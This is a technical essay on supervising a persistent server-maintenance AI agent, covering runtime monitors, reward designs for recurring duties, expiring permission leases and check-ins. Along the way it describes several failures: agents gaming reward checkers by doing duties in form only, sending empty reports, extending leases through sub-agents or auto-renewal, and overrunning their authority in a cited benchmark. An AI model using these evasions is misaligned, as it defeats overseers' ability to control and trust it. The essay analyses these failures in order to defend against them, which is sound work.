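| Tool | Order and prohibitions | Time limits | When it can report a missing duty |
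|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Yes | No | When the agent tries to end its session |
| ContrAgent | Yes | In actions, with clock time as an add-on | When the agent next acts, or at the end of the session |
| MonPoly | Yes | Yes, in clock time | At the next logged event |

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which checks each tool call before the agent makes it. A developer writes rules such as "before showing an order, identify the customer" or "after opening a file, close it". Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logic, and a solver checks whether some continuation could still comply with the rules. If none could, the model has to produce a different call. On customer-service tasks, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance from 77.4% to 100%, and the agent also completed slightly more tasks.

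Agent-C's "after" rules have no deadline. If an agent opens a file in March and hasn't closed it by December, it still complies, because it could close the file later. Agent-C finds a violation only if the agent tries to finish with the file open, which never happens in a session without an end. Agent-C also assumes that every trace ends, so it can't express GF report. The closest rule, "after every report there is another report", can't hold in any finite trace that contains a report, so Agent-C would reject the first report if it applied the rule literally.

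Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, gives each rule an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. In tests on written customer-service procedures, it raised the agent's rate of correctly refusing forbidden tasks from 32% to 98% and barely changed its success on permitted tasks. With the same procedures in the prompt, the agent correctly refused 94% of forbidden tasks, but its success on permitted tasks fell from 91% to 64%.

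In ContrAgent, a duty with no deadline stays pending until the session ends. The software then asks the agent to perform it and records a failure if the agent doesn't. Its formal rules count the agent's actions, so a rule can require a report within four actions. If the first three actions included no report, enforcing that rule would block any fourth action that wasn't one. This guarantees reports from an agent that keeps working, but not from one that has crashed. ContrAgent can also test how much clock time has passed since an event, but Xiao and colleagues leave this test out of their formal model, and the software runs its tests only when something happens.

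If the owner specifies check-ins under the assumption "the engineer is always online", that assumption fails permanently the first evening the engineer goes offline, and the agent no longer has to meet its guarantee. The engineer's presence belongs in the guarantee as a trigger: "whenever the engineer comes online with decisions waiting, ask".

MonPoly is a general-purpose monitor that predates language-model agents and handles clock time directly. Kekatos and colleagues gave it a rule that an agent may export data only within 24 hours of consent. It accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged an identical one after 48 hours. They wrote these logs themselves, so the test shows that the rule works but not how often agents break it. The same logic can detect an overdue audit by requiring, at every logged moment, that an audit happened in the past six hours. Because this rule is checked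 only at logged moments, an outside clock must add regular entries in case the agent stops logging.

None of these timing rules establishes that a report is true. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that their monitor could not detect about 29% of the attacks in one benchmark because those attacks were harmful only in what their text said. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos et al., 2026) addresses this by combining rules about order and time windows with checks on whether written text agrees with structured data. For a status report, that could mean comparing "all backups succeeded" with the backup system's own records.

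Blocking an agent until it performs a duty may also lead it to perform the duty uselessly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes one study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. ContrAgent got much better results, so this isn't inevitable. Still, an agent that can't start its next repair until it has reported has a reason to send an empty report, so the owner should combine the block with a check on the report's content.

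The plain timers require only ordinary code and someone to receive the alarms. Levy and Berger describe a legal department at a large aerospace company where an employee-built agent had begun handling sensitive work. When someone asked how the department would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would be alerted, no one could answer. They also point out that an auditor built on a language model can fail in the same ways as the agents it checks. A timer program can stop too, so it should message the operations team every morning to confirm that it is running, and the team should investigate if the message doesn't arrive.

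## Training agents to keep every duty going

A monitor can show that the server agent has stopped auditing its logs. Training might make the agent less likely to stop. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more total reward. An agent with no planned end could collect an infinite total in many different ways, so most methods discount future rewards. A reward t steps away counts for only γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1.

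### How ordinary rewards starve a duty

With a discount factor of 0.99, a benefit 500 steps away keeps about 0.7% of its value. For an agent that wakes every half hour, 500 steps is just over ten days. Suppose each repair gives a reward of 1, and the agent must choose between one more repair and an audit that would expose an intruder who will otherwise destroy the servers in ten days, ending all later repairs. At one repair per step, those later repairs are worth 100 on the day of the attack but 0.66 today, which is less than the reward for one repair now. The agent therefore gets more discounted reward by doing the repair and losing the servers.

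A discount factor of 0.999 would reverse that choice. But Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that learning becomes slower and less stable as the factor approaches 1. The factor a designer needs also depends on how the environment behaves, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance.

Adding up rewards can also make it optimal to neglect a duty entirely, and no discount factor can fix this. Suppose duty A earns 1, duty B earns 0.9, and the agent does one of them per step. Alternating earns an average of 0.95 per step and always doing A earns 1, so the best policy never does B. If B's reward is raised to 1.1, the best policy never does A. If both earn 1, every schedule earns the same reward, including those that never do one of the duties.

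Summed reward also doesn't distinguish a policy that performs a duty reliably from one that performs it often only with luck. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) compares a policy that is certain to succeed once every ten steps with one that either succeeds at every step or never succeeds, with equal probability. If each success earns 1, the first policy averages 0.1 per step and the second 0.5. An owner who wants the duty to continue should prefer the first, but training on the sum would select the second.

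### Rewarding complete rounds

The usual remedy is to pair the environment with an automaton, a small state machine that tracks events and records which duties the agent has left to perform. For the server agent, the automaton keeps a list of the duties that the agent hasn't performed since its last reward. When the list is empty, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the list refills. An agent that sends a hundred status reports in a row receives nothing until it has also checked in, renewed its permission and audited its logs. In the example with duties A and B, the best policy now alternates between them.

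The list is part of what the agent observes, so the agent can tell which duties remain without remembering its history. The list serves the same purpose as the round-robin counter but lets the agent choose the order of the duties. With four duties, there are only 15 possible lists.

Rewarding each completed round isn't enough if the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose one course of action completes ten rounds in the first 40 steps and then permanently breaks the audit tool. Another spends 300 steps on preparation and then completes a round every four steps forever. With a reward of 1 per round and a discount factor of 0.99, the first is worth about 8.1 and the second about 1.2, so the agent would prefer the first.

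Hahn and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the agent only when it reaches a special end state. During training, each completed round has a small probability, 1 − ζ, of moving the agent to that state. An agent that completes k rounds and then stops for good reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, while an agent that keeps completing rounds is certain to reach it eventually.

| Rounds completed before the agent stops for good | Chance of the reward, ζ = 0.99 | Chance of the reward, ζ = 0.9999 |
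|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| The agent never stops | 100% | 100% |

They prove that once ζ is close enough to 1, any policy that maximises the chance of this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the original formula. ζ is close enough if (1 − ζ) × f is less than δ, where f is the largest number of rounds that any policy would be expected to complete before its behaviour settles into a permanent pattern, and δ is the difference in success probability between the best policy and the next best. Neither f nor δ is known before training, so a designer has to guess ζ. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states.

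Hahn and colleagues tested the method on 21 small models, the largest with 122 states, and confirmed the learner's success probabilities with a separate program. In one model, the learner must choose between two chains of states. The first produces successes along the way but ends where there are none, while the second produces none until its end, where they continue forever. When ζ was low, the learner rated the chains equally and chose between them at random, so it succeeded half the time. Above a certain value of ζ, it always chose the second. In theory any ζ works for this model, because one of the policies is certain to succeed, but at low values the learner's estimates were too rough to separate the two chains.

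### Discounting only when a round is complete

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out a practical weakness in the lottery. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state and updates it from the estimates for the next state. Without discounting, the estimates for a loop of states that never leads to a reward can stay at their starting values. If they all start at 1, every update leaves them at 1.

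Bozkurt and colleagues instead use two discount factors. When the agent completes a round, it earns 1 − γ_B, and the method multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. At all other steps the agent earns nothing, and the method discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. In their experiments γ_B was 0.99 and γ was 0.99999. Waiting therefore barely reduces the total reward, and the total for an agent that stops after k rounds can't exceed 1 − γ_Bᵏ, the same expression as in the lottery. They prove that as both factors approach 1, with γ approaching much faster, the value of a policy approaches its probability of completing rounds forever. As with the lottery, training selects the right policy once the factors pass some threshold that depends on the environment.

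In one test of their method, a simulated robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, while avoiding a danger zone and alerting an adult if the baby woke up. The robot learned to go back and forth as required, even though it moved in the intended direction only 80% of the time. However, training took 100,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each, or as many as 100 million steps, for a grid of 20 cells and an automaton of 47 states.

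The scheme does little to limit the gaps between rounds. At the published settings, an agent that completes a round every 12 steps has a value of about 0.99, and one that takes 1,000 steps per round has a value of about 0.50. The theorem requires the factors to approach 1, and as they do, both values approach 1. That is correct for a formula such as GF audit, which sets no time limit, but an owner who needs an audit every 12 steps would have to add that limit to the reward separately.

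### A reward for each duty, once per round

An agent rewarded only at the end of a round may explore for a long time before its first reward. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*, reward each duty separately. They keep a tracking set of the duties not yet done in the current round. The agent earns a reward only for doing a duty in the set, and that duty is then removed. The set refills only after the agent has done every duty. The server agent would earn up to four rewards per round, so it would learn sooner which actions help.

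This also fixes the example with rewards of 1 and 0.9. The first A earns 1, but a second A earns nothing until the agent has done B, so doing A forever earns only that one reward. Cai and colleagues prove a general version, in which either the rewarded states for all the duties recur forever or none of them do, so an agent can't keep collecting rewards for reports while neglecting the audit.

The same rule causes trouble when a duty becomes impossible. If the engineer leaves and nobody takes over, the round never ends and the agent soon earns nothing for reports and audits either. Cai and colleagues consider a robot that must keep visiting two places, one of which floodwater has cut off. They let the agent move the automaton forward as if it had made the visit, with a penalty that reflects how far its behaviour departs from the specification. Keeping the rounds going takes priority over minimising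 the total penalty.

If one of an agent's duties is to check in with an engineer, training can penalize the agent for carrying on without an answer. The penalty has to be high enough that the agent still asks whenever the engineer is available. A designer could avoid the penalty by removing the check-in from the agent's recurring duties while the engineer is away, but then something the agent can't influence has to determine when the engineer is away.

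The choice of automaton can matter as much as the reward. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for testing reward schemes on small models. In one comparison, the researchers trained a learner on a model with 108 decision points, using each of two automata that express the same formula. After 2,000 episodes with one automaton, the learner reliably found a policy that always succeeded. With the other, it usually learned one that succeeded half the time, probably because that automaton made it commit early to one way of satisfying the formula.

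### Average reward and ever-longer gaps

The experiments so far restart the environment many times, but a persistent agent runs in one long deployment. Kazemi and colleagues therefore drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step over one unbroken run. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time the automaton registers a success. It can also reset the automaton, at a penalty, so that an early wrong transition doesn't leave it stuck.

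With a large enough penalty, a standard average-reward method provably converges to a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The proof mainly assumes that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other, and that the formula stays true if any finite history is added in front of it. GF audit meets the second condition because an agent that neglected audits for a year can still perform infinitely many afterwards. "An audit at least every 12 steps" doesn't meet it, because one late audit violates the requirement permanently.

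A server agent may well violate the first assumption. If it deletes the only backup or loses a permission that nobody will restore, it can't return to its earlier state. Kazemi and colleagues relax the condition for formulas like GF audit, but only to allow extra states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. The theorem still doesn't cover irreversible failures that the agent could have avoided. This is a problem for training in a live deployment, where the agent learns partly by making mistakes.

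Average reward can also lead an agent to neglect its main work. If it earned 1 per round of duties and nothing else, it would do its four duties in four steps, start again and never repair a server. Kazemi and colleagues study a better objective, in which the agent earns as much as possible from other work while still satisfying the formula with the highest possible probability. In their example, an agent earns 1 for each step in one state and nothing in another, which it has to visit infinitely often. If it works for k steps between visits, it averages k/(k + 2) per step, which is 0.8 for k = 8 and 0.98 for k = 98. A longer gap always earns more, and the average reaches 1 only if the gaps grow without limit.

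An agent trained on this objective therefore has a reason to space its reports further and further apart, like the one that reports at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. It could satisfy the formula perfectly and be of no use to the operations team. Kazemi and colleagues' method first produces a policy with finite memory that comes as close to the optimum as the designer likes. They also describe a further step towards the exact optimum, but an owner would do better to stop before it.

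Their method uses random inspections: at each step there is a small probability that the agent must show it can still satisfy the formula, and it loses reward until it does. Random inspections set no firm limit on the gap, though. If they came every 12 steps on average, about 1 in 65 waits between inspections would exceed 48 steps. To enforce a limit, the automaton has to count the steps since each duty was last done. The server agent's four limits allow at most 2,304 combinations of these counts while every duty is on time, so a small scheduler could learn the timing with ordinary methods.

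### Putting one duty ahead of another

An owner may care more about some duties than others. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) study an agent that must keep one duty going with at least a given probability and, within that constraint, maximize the probability that another duty also continues. For example, a company could require a 99% probability that audits never stop, then look for the policy most likely to keep reports going too.

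One of their examples has the same structure as Randour's junction, where a controller without memory always takes the same branch. Choosing randomly between two such controllers at the start doesn't help, because each run still serves only one duty. If audits must continue with 90% probability, reports can continue with at most 10%. Alternating between the branches keeps both duties going with certainty. Wagner and colleagues prove that one extra bit of memory is always enough in their setting, provided the agent may also choose randomly between two fixed policies at the start.

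They also give a learning algorithm that needs at most on the order of 1/p + B/ε² samples for each action in each state, ignoring logarithmic factors. ε is the acceptable error, B is an upper bound on the expected number of steps before the agent's behaviour settles, and p is the smallest probability of certain rare transitions. They prove that no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer samples.

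The 1/p term arises because an agent needs many attempts to tell a rare event from an impossible one. Suppose the usual way of renewing a permission works forever in half of all deployments and fails forever in the rest. A second way relies on a service that seems never to respond. If that service responds to even one in 10,000 requests, an agent that keeps asking will eventually get every renewal, so the second way is better for keeping renewals going. If the service never responds, the second way is useless. Telling these cases apart takes about 10,000 requests.

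The guarantee requires finitely many states, a simulator that can start from any of them, and limits on B and p that the designer knows in advance. Without those limits, the method still converges eventually, but nobody can say how long that will take. The method also handles only one constraint. An owner with four duties could use an automaton to merge several into one target, but would then get a single probability for the whole group.

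A requirement that audits continue with 90% probability allows them to stop permanently in one deployment out of ten. It doesn't require the agent to perform nine out of every ten audits.

### What a finite amount of practice can't settle

Wagner and colleagues need a known value of p because of a more general limit, for which they cite Yang, Littman and Carbin. Under a common standard in learning theory, an algorithm must be likely to find a policy close to the best one within a number of samples fixed in advance. That number may depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that an algorithm can meet this standard for a temporal-logic formula only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula holds. GF audit does not satisfy this condition, nor do nearly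 all other rules about endless runs.

A faster way of auditing might have a one-in-a-million chance, per use, of permanently breaking the audit tool. An agent that relies on it will almost certainly stop auditing some day, whereas it never will if the probability is zero. Even with the one-in-a-million risk, there is a 99% chance that the learner sees no breakage in 10,000 trials, in which case it can't tell a perfect policy from one that is bound to fail. More trials don't remove the problem, because the true probability could be smaller still.

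Over a fixed period, such a small risk hardly matters. A 30-day deployment has 1,440 half-hour steps, and even if the agent used the faster method at every step, the tool would have only about a 0.14% chance of breaking. A learner that failed to detect the risk would still be within any reasonable margin of error.

A rule that limits the gap also needs an end date, as a monitor's verdict does. One such rule is "no gap longer than 12 steps during the first 30 days".

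### From small models to language-model agents

These theorems cover environments whose states can be stored in a table. A language-model agent's state is a growing text, and the agent almost never sees the same text twice. Its policy is a large neural network, which training adjusts gradually, with no guarantee of finding the best policy. Kazemi and colleagues cite an argument that discounting isn't a well-defined objective for such networks in endless tasks, since there may be no single policy that is best from every starting point. The reward designs can still be used for language-model agents, but without their guarantees.

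Training episodes also usually end long before a deployment would. If an episode lasts exactly 200 steps, a benefit at step 500 doesn't count. Ending episodes at random doesn't solve this. An episode with a 1% chance of ending at each step lasts 100 steps on average, and the expected total reward is the same as with a discount factor of 0.99. The trainer can therefore bring back the first cause of starvation without choosing a discount factor. Short episodes affect rare duties most. A weekly audit falls due every 336 half-hour steps, so an agent trained on 200-step episodes that always begin just after an audit would never see one fall due.

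The most serious difference is that Cai and colleagues assume the agent can see exactly which events have happened in each state. It is easy to tell when a robot has reached its charger, but with a language-model agent, a program has to check whether a piece of text counts as an audit. If the program accepts any file called "audit findings", training will favour the easiest way to produce such a file. An agent could then earn the maximum reward by performing every duty on time but in form only. Training could make this failure worse than in an untrained agent, because it gives the agent thousands of attempts to find out what the program accepts.

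### Training with compaction

Some recent work trains language models under the conditions that make them lose instructions. *CompactionRL* (2026) includes compaction in each training episode, so the model is trained to write the summaries as well as to do the task.

Task success is a weak measure of a summary's quality, since many later actions also affect the result. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct signal. After each compaction, the model continues from its summary, and the software calculates how likely the same model would have been to write each word of that continuation if it still had the original history. Summaries that change the model's behaviour less receive a higher reward, and the model also learns to act as it would have with the full history. With a small Qwen model and a 32,000-token context, this raised scores by 4.6 points on a web-research benchmark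 and 4.3 points on a software benchmark, compared with training on task success alone. The advantage was larger with a 16,000-token context, where the model had to compact more often.

This method is promising for standing duties, because a summary that omits the audit should change what the agent does when an audit falls due. However, the comparison covers only the period before the next compaction or the end of the episode. If the audit falls due after that, the software doesn't measure the effect of losing the instruction, and the next summary is written from a text that no longer contains it. The method also preserves bad habits, since an agent that neglects audits with its full history in view will earn a high score for a summary that leads to the same neglect.

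Jiang and colleagues tested only tasks that end, with at most three compactions each. Their software keeps the original task instruction word for word after every compaction, so a duty written there wouldn't depend on the summary. For most owners, writing a standing duty into that instruction is a cheaper way to protect it than training.

### Training for delayed intentions

Most work on prospective memory so far has left the model unchanged. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) stores each intention for a small model as a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). Ordinary code manages the status and checks the clock, and the model only judges whether an event has happened. The method works without further training. A duty marked "done" would never come up again, so for a recurring duty the software would have to create a new entry each time or reset the old one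 to "pending".

Bei and colleagues also keep the model's weights fixed. Their agent improves between episodes by collecting written advice. One model reads the scorer's feedback and proposes general checks, such as whether the agent has treated an action as complete after only issuing it. A second model compares each proposed check with past successes and failures before the agent adopts it. An owner can read and correct this advice, unlike a change in a network's weights, but it helps only if the agent consults it at the right moment.

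Liu and Gabriel offer PM-Bench partly as a place to develop training methods. Training would require many more simulated weeks, because a model trained repeatedly on one week could learn when that week's 83 tasks fall due. It would also require a penalty that carries over from one day to the next, so that an agent that never performs a routine scores worse than one that misses seven unrelated tasks.

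### A proposal for the server agent

None of the work above trains a language model to keep several recurring duties going through a long deployment. The design below combines ideas from that work, and every part of it is an untested proposal.

Each training episode would begin at a random point in a simulated deployment, with a history, logs and a different amount of time since each duty was last done. A 200-step episode could then begin five days after the last weekly audit. Some episodes would begin just after a compaction, with a summary that mentions the duties and a duty file the agent can open, and others with a summary that omits them.

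Each repair would earn 1 point. Performing a duty would earn nothing, but the agent would lose a fixed penalty of c points for every step that a duty was overdue. In the simple one-job-per-step model, an agent that stretches the gap for a duty from its limit L to a longer gap g frees 1/L − 1/g of its steps for repairs, but loses an average of c(g − L)/g points per step. The penalty outweighs the gain whenever c is greater than 1/L. For the server agent's four limits, any c above 1/4 is enough. With c = 1, an agent that gave up audits would gain one repair every 12 steps and lose 12 points in the same time.

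This reward avoids both of the original problems. The penalty starts as soon as the duty is late, so discounting barely reduces it, and extra reporting cannot cancel the penalty for a missing audit. The agent also has no reason to audit more often than necessary, as it would if each audit earned a reward. But the calculation depends on there being a timetable that meets all the limits. If none exists, the agent will learn to choose which duty to neglect, so the trainer should first check that there is one.

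A timer outside the agent would apply the penalty until independent evidence showed that the duty had been done. For audits, the trainer could plant errors in some of the logs and, if the agent's findings miss them, restore the full penalty as counted from the original deadline. The trainer should vary the planted errors and save some kinds for the final test, since the agent may otherwise learn to look only for the kinds that are planted in training. For check-ins, a simulated engineer could answer at realistic hours, and each question could carry a small, separate penalty so that the agent doesn't ask trivial ones to reset the timer.

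The final test should run far longer than the training episodes, for example 1,440 steps if the episodes were 200 steps long. It should also compare the trained agent with an untrained copy of the same model that has a separate scheduled job for each duty. If the untrained copy keeps its duties just as well, the owner can skip the training and either save the money or spend it on more thorough audits.

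## Permissions that expire and check-ins that must be answered

Neither training nor a good timetable guarantees that the server agent will keep asking for supervision. In case it stops, its owner can give it a lease, a permission that expires at a fixed time unless someone renews it.

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the method for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, nobody can change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes, the server only has to wait for the lease to expire, which takes at most ten seconds in their example. They contrast this with the Andrew file system, which in effect gave computers endless leases and promised to tell them about changes. If the connection failed, a computer could keep using an outdated file until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later.

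A lease expires after a set time, so the server can treat it as ended even if it receives no message. Similarly, if a company grants only four-hour permissions and then grants none for four hours, it knows that they have all expired, even if it has lost its list of agents. An owner can cancel an agent's open-ended permission, but only after someone realises there is a reason to.

Short leases add little traffic to a file server. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, a ten-second lease cut the messages needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of the number without leases, and total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with endless leases. Renewing an agent's lease may require an engineer's attention instead of a short exchange between two machines, so the term has to be hours rather than seconds.

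### One missed check-in

Suppose the engineer answers the server agent's questions at 9:00 on Friday, so the next answer is due by 12:00. At 10:00, compaction removes the check-in instruction. At 11:00, the company decides to retire one of the servers. The agent would have learned of this decision at its next check-in.

With an open-ended permission, the agent keeps maintaining that server. If the engineer happens to look on Monday at 9:00, the agent will have worked for 72 hours without an answer from anyone. If nobody looks, it will continue for the rest of the deployment.

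If a four-hour lease starts when the engineer answers, the agent loses its access at 13:00 on Friday. A half-hour command that began just before then may still finish, so the agent can act for at most four and a half hours without a new answer. In general, this limit is the term of the lease plus the duration of the longest command that the servers won't interrupt.

| Arrangement | What ends the stretch | Longest time without an answer |
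|---|---|---|
| Open-ended permission | Someone happens to notice | No limit |
| Open-ended permission with an alarm after 3 hours | Someone acts on the alarm | 3 hours plus the response time |
| Four-hour lease, renewed whenever the agent asks | Nothing, as long as the agent keeps asking | No limit |
| Four-hour lease, renewed only when the engineer answers | The lease expires | 4.5 hours |

The third arrangement is easy to set up by accident, because a short script can renew a permission automatically. Gray and Cheriton point out that a computer that renews its leases early will keep renewing them even when idle. In practice, an agent with such a script has an open-ended permission, although its access log shows a new expiry time every few hours.

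A four-hour lease can also run too long if it is based on old information. Suppose the agent checks the servers and sends its questions at 6:00, and the engineer answers at 9:00. If the lease starts with the answer, it ends at 13:00, when the information is seven hours old. If it starts when the agent gathered the information, it ends at 10:00.

Delegation can remove the limit. An agent that starts a sub-agent at 12:59 with a fresh four-hour lease has extended its work to 16:59, and the sub-agent could do the same. A sub-agent's lease should therefore end no later than the lease of the agent that started it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, similarly required sub-agents to stay within the original agent's limits and obey any request to stop.

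### Who should hold the timer

The timer should run outside the agent, which may forget the time, misjudge it, or carry on because there is more it could usefully do. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks that each had a permitted solution and a tempting shortcut beyond the agent's authority. One kind of violation, continuing past the period intended for the task, occurred in 0.5% to 22% of tasks depending on the model, and in 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model with the lowest rate completed only 27% of its tasks, so it had fewer chances to overrun. Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents, so these figures don't show how often agents overrun in ordinary use.

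A scheduler keeps time better than an agent does, but it may share a machine with the agent and crash with it, and scheduled jobs sometimes fail to run. An agent that administers servers may also be able to edit its own schedule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a program that reviews a coding agent's actions before they take effect. By default, the program blocks the agent from changing its own permission settings, turning off logging or installing scheduled jobs that would outlast its session.

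An outside service avoids these problems. It can sound an alarm when an expected signal doesn't arrive, or it can issue permissions that expire. The two behave differently when the service itself breaks:

| Timer | If the model forgets | If the agent's machine crashes | If the timer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the agent | Nobody hears | Nobody hears | Nobody hears |
| In a scheduler on the same machine | The job still starts | Nobody hears | Nobody hears |
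| In an outside alarm | The team gets an alert | The team gets an alert | Nobody hears |
| In an outside permission service | Access ends | Access ends | Access ends |

A broken permission service is easier to notice than a broken alarm. Without new permissions, the agent stops within four hours and someone asks why, whereas a broken alarm is silent, just like a working alarm with nothing to report. The owner should use both, because the alarm at 12:00 gives the team an hour to investigate before the permission expires at 13:00, and the expiry limits the damage if nobody reads the alarm.

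The servers also have to enforce the lease by rejecting commands that arrive after it ends. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker kind of lease used by coding agents at a design-software company. Each agent claims a piece of work by writing a marker with an expiry time in shared records, and the others check for markers before they start. Two agents can still check at the same moment, find no marker and both start. That is tolerable when the lease is only meant to avoid duplicate work, but a lease meant to stop an unsupervised agent shouldn't depend on the agent checking it.

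Gray and Cheriton note that a computer with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server, while a fast clock only causes early renewals. For the server agent, the relevant clock is on the machine that accepts or rejects commands. If that clock ran 1% slow, a four-hour lease would last about two and a half minutes too long.

The engineer could also send renewals without waiting for the agent to ask. Gray and Cheriton suggest something similar for widely shared files, where the server regularly extends everyone's leases except those on a file that is about to change. The agent could then forget to ask without losing its access, but the engineer would have to remember to send the renewals.

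### Signals sent before and after the work

An alarm that sounds when an expected signal is missing can catch only failures that stop the signal. Suppose the server agent runs a log audit every six hours and signals at the start of each one, but every audit crashes two minutes later. The alarm service receives 1,460 signals in a year and never sounds, although the agent hasn't completed any audits. A start signal proves only that the scheduler woke the agent and the connection worked.

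Pang and colleagues met the same problem with software releases. Their deployment system once accepted a request before the running version had changed, so an agent that took the acceptance as success would have been wrong. They now require evidence from the running system, including its version and whether it is healthy. In their records, five code changes reached the final approval before a test release. Three were released with such evidence, and two stopped before release. This is a small sample from one company with no comparison group, but it shows that the procedure can work in a commercial product.

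The timer on the audit's alarm should therefore reset only when complete findings arrive. A start signal is still worth sending, because if no findings follow it, the team knows that the agent woke up and then got stuck.

### Stops that nobody wanted

A lease will sometimes stop an agent that was working well. Suppose engineers work in shifts that cover day and night. The agent sends its questions two and a half hours after the last answer and repeats them every half hour. Each message has an 80% chance of being answered within half an hour, and otherwise is never answered.

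| Term of the lease | Messages before it ends | Chance of a needless stop per renewal | Roughly how often | Longest time without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 | 20% | Almost twice a day | 3.5 hours |
| 4 hours | 3 | 0.8% | Every two weeks | 4.5 hours |
| 5 hours | 5 | 0.03% | Once a year | 5.5 hours |

Two extra hours make needless stops very rare, as long as missing one message doesn't make an engineer more likely to miss the next. That condition fails when the engineer is asleep and will miss all five messages, rather than just busy and able to answer, say, the third.

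If nobody is on shift overnight to renew it, a four-hour lease granted at 17:00 leaves the agent idle from 21:00 until morning. The owner could grant separate leases, perhaps 17 hours for reading logs and restarting failed services and four hours for updates and deletions. Some evidence suggests that routine monitoring suits the longer lease. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents, and system health checks during heartbeats scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk. A Claude model assigned these scores from limited context, so they are a rough guide.

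Expiry can also leave work half done, such as an update that has reached only some of the servers. The agent should start a job only if the time left on its lease exceeds the longest that such a job has taken before. With a lease from 9:00 to 13:00, it could start a two-hour update any time before 11:00. A five-hour database migration would never fit and would need its own permission. The owner can also allow the agent another half hour after expiry, only to finish or undo current work, but this lengthens the time the agent runs unsupervised.

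In its 2025 text, OpenAI told models to prepare for abrupt shutdown before taking irreversible steps, such as by making backups, doing a dry run and writing down how to reverse the action. After an interruption, Pang and colleagues' agents reread the project's current state and look for work that has already taken effect before repeating anything. The server agent needs to do the same, because its notes may end at "updating server 7" even though the update finished a minute after the lease expired.

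For some systems, stopping is dangerous. If the agent keeps a hospital's servers running, a missed check-in should transfer the work to a person or a simpler program.

### Approving by habit

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts and that people stop paying close attention after a while. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness.

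Suppose one engineer supervises ten agents that each check in three times per working day. At five minutes per check-in, the engineer spends two and a half hours a day on them. If one request in 200 should be refused, one comes up about every seven working days, after a long run of acceptable requests. An owner can find out whether the engineer is still reading the requests by occasionally inserting a harmless one that should be refused and counting how many of these the engineer approves.

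In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, people supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, with the rate rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

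Supervision by interruption works only if someone is watching. The figures come from interactive sessions, where half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds and the user is usually nearby. Nobody interrupts the server agent at three in the morning, so it carries on unless it is working under a lease that expires.

The same data suggest writing check-ins as choices, which an engineer can't answer by reflex. When Claude stopped on its own, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval in only 11%. An engineer has to think about "Should I retire server 7 or repair it?" but can answer "May I continue?" with almost no thought. OpenAI similarly warned in 2025 that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything.

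Handing approvals to another model reduces the load but introduces new errors. Anthropic's reviewing program blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions that had exceeded what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the program identified the danger but wrongly counted an earlier remark as consent. Pang and colleagues guard against this by tying each approval to one action, one target and one exact version, and letting an agent use it only once. A renewal for the server agent could likewise name the servers and the kinds of work it covers.

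### What developers ask of their agents

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec included something close to a lease. Before an agent worked on its own, it and the user had to agree on which goals it could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it must pause. OpenAI suggested recording this scope in a form with fields for the latest time and maximum cost. Every scope had to include a shutdown timer, after which the agent would stop until someone confirmed a new scope. Neither developers nor users could override the rule. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

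OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement for situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds them similar overall. A new section requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs that oversight has been compromised. Models also must not delegate to get around restrictions. However, users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects.

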